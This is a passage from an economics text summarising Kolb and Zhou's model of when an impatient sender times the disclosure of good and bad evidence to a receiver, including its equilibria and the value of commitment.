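If the bad state is permanent (λ₀ = 0) and λ₁ = 0.5, a sender with r = 0.5 holds back good evidence when the prior is above 0.5, and one with r = 4.5 does so only when it is above 0.9. In the equilibrium that Kolb and Zhou construct for high priors, the sender publishes nothing at first, then releases old evidence at random times and at an increasing rate, and finally publishes new evidence as it arrives.

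Impatience thus leads the sender to publish good evidence sooner, but it can also lead her to hide undated bad evidence. Publishing bad evidence lowers the receiver's belief immediately and helps the sender only later, by ending his suspicion that she is hiding something. Kolb and Zhou show that a sufficiently impatient sender can delay publishing it beyond any given date. In one equilibrium she publishes bad evidence only in periodic bursts, when enough of it may be old that the receiver's belief falls less.

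Commitment would not raise this sender's expected payoff, because her payoff is proportional to the receiver's belief, which on average follows the same path whatever she discloses. The adoption sender gains from commitment because her payoff jumps at a threshold. The date of the evidence would also matter less to her. If quality never changes, both switching rates are zero and the condition for delay becomes p₀ > 1, which cannot hold, so she would never hold back proof of quality to make it look recent.
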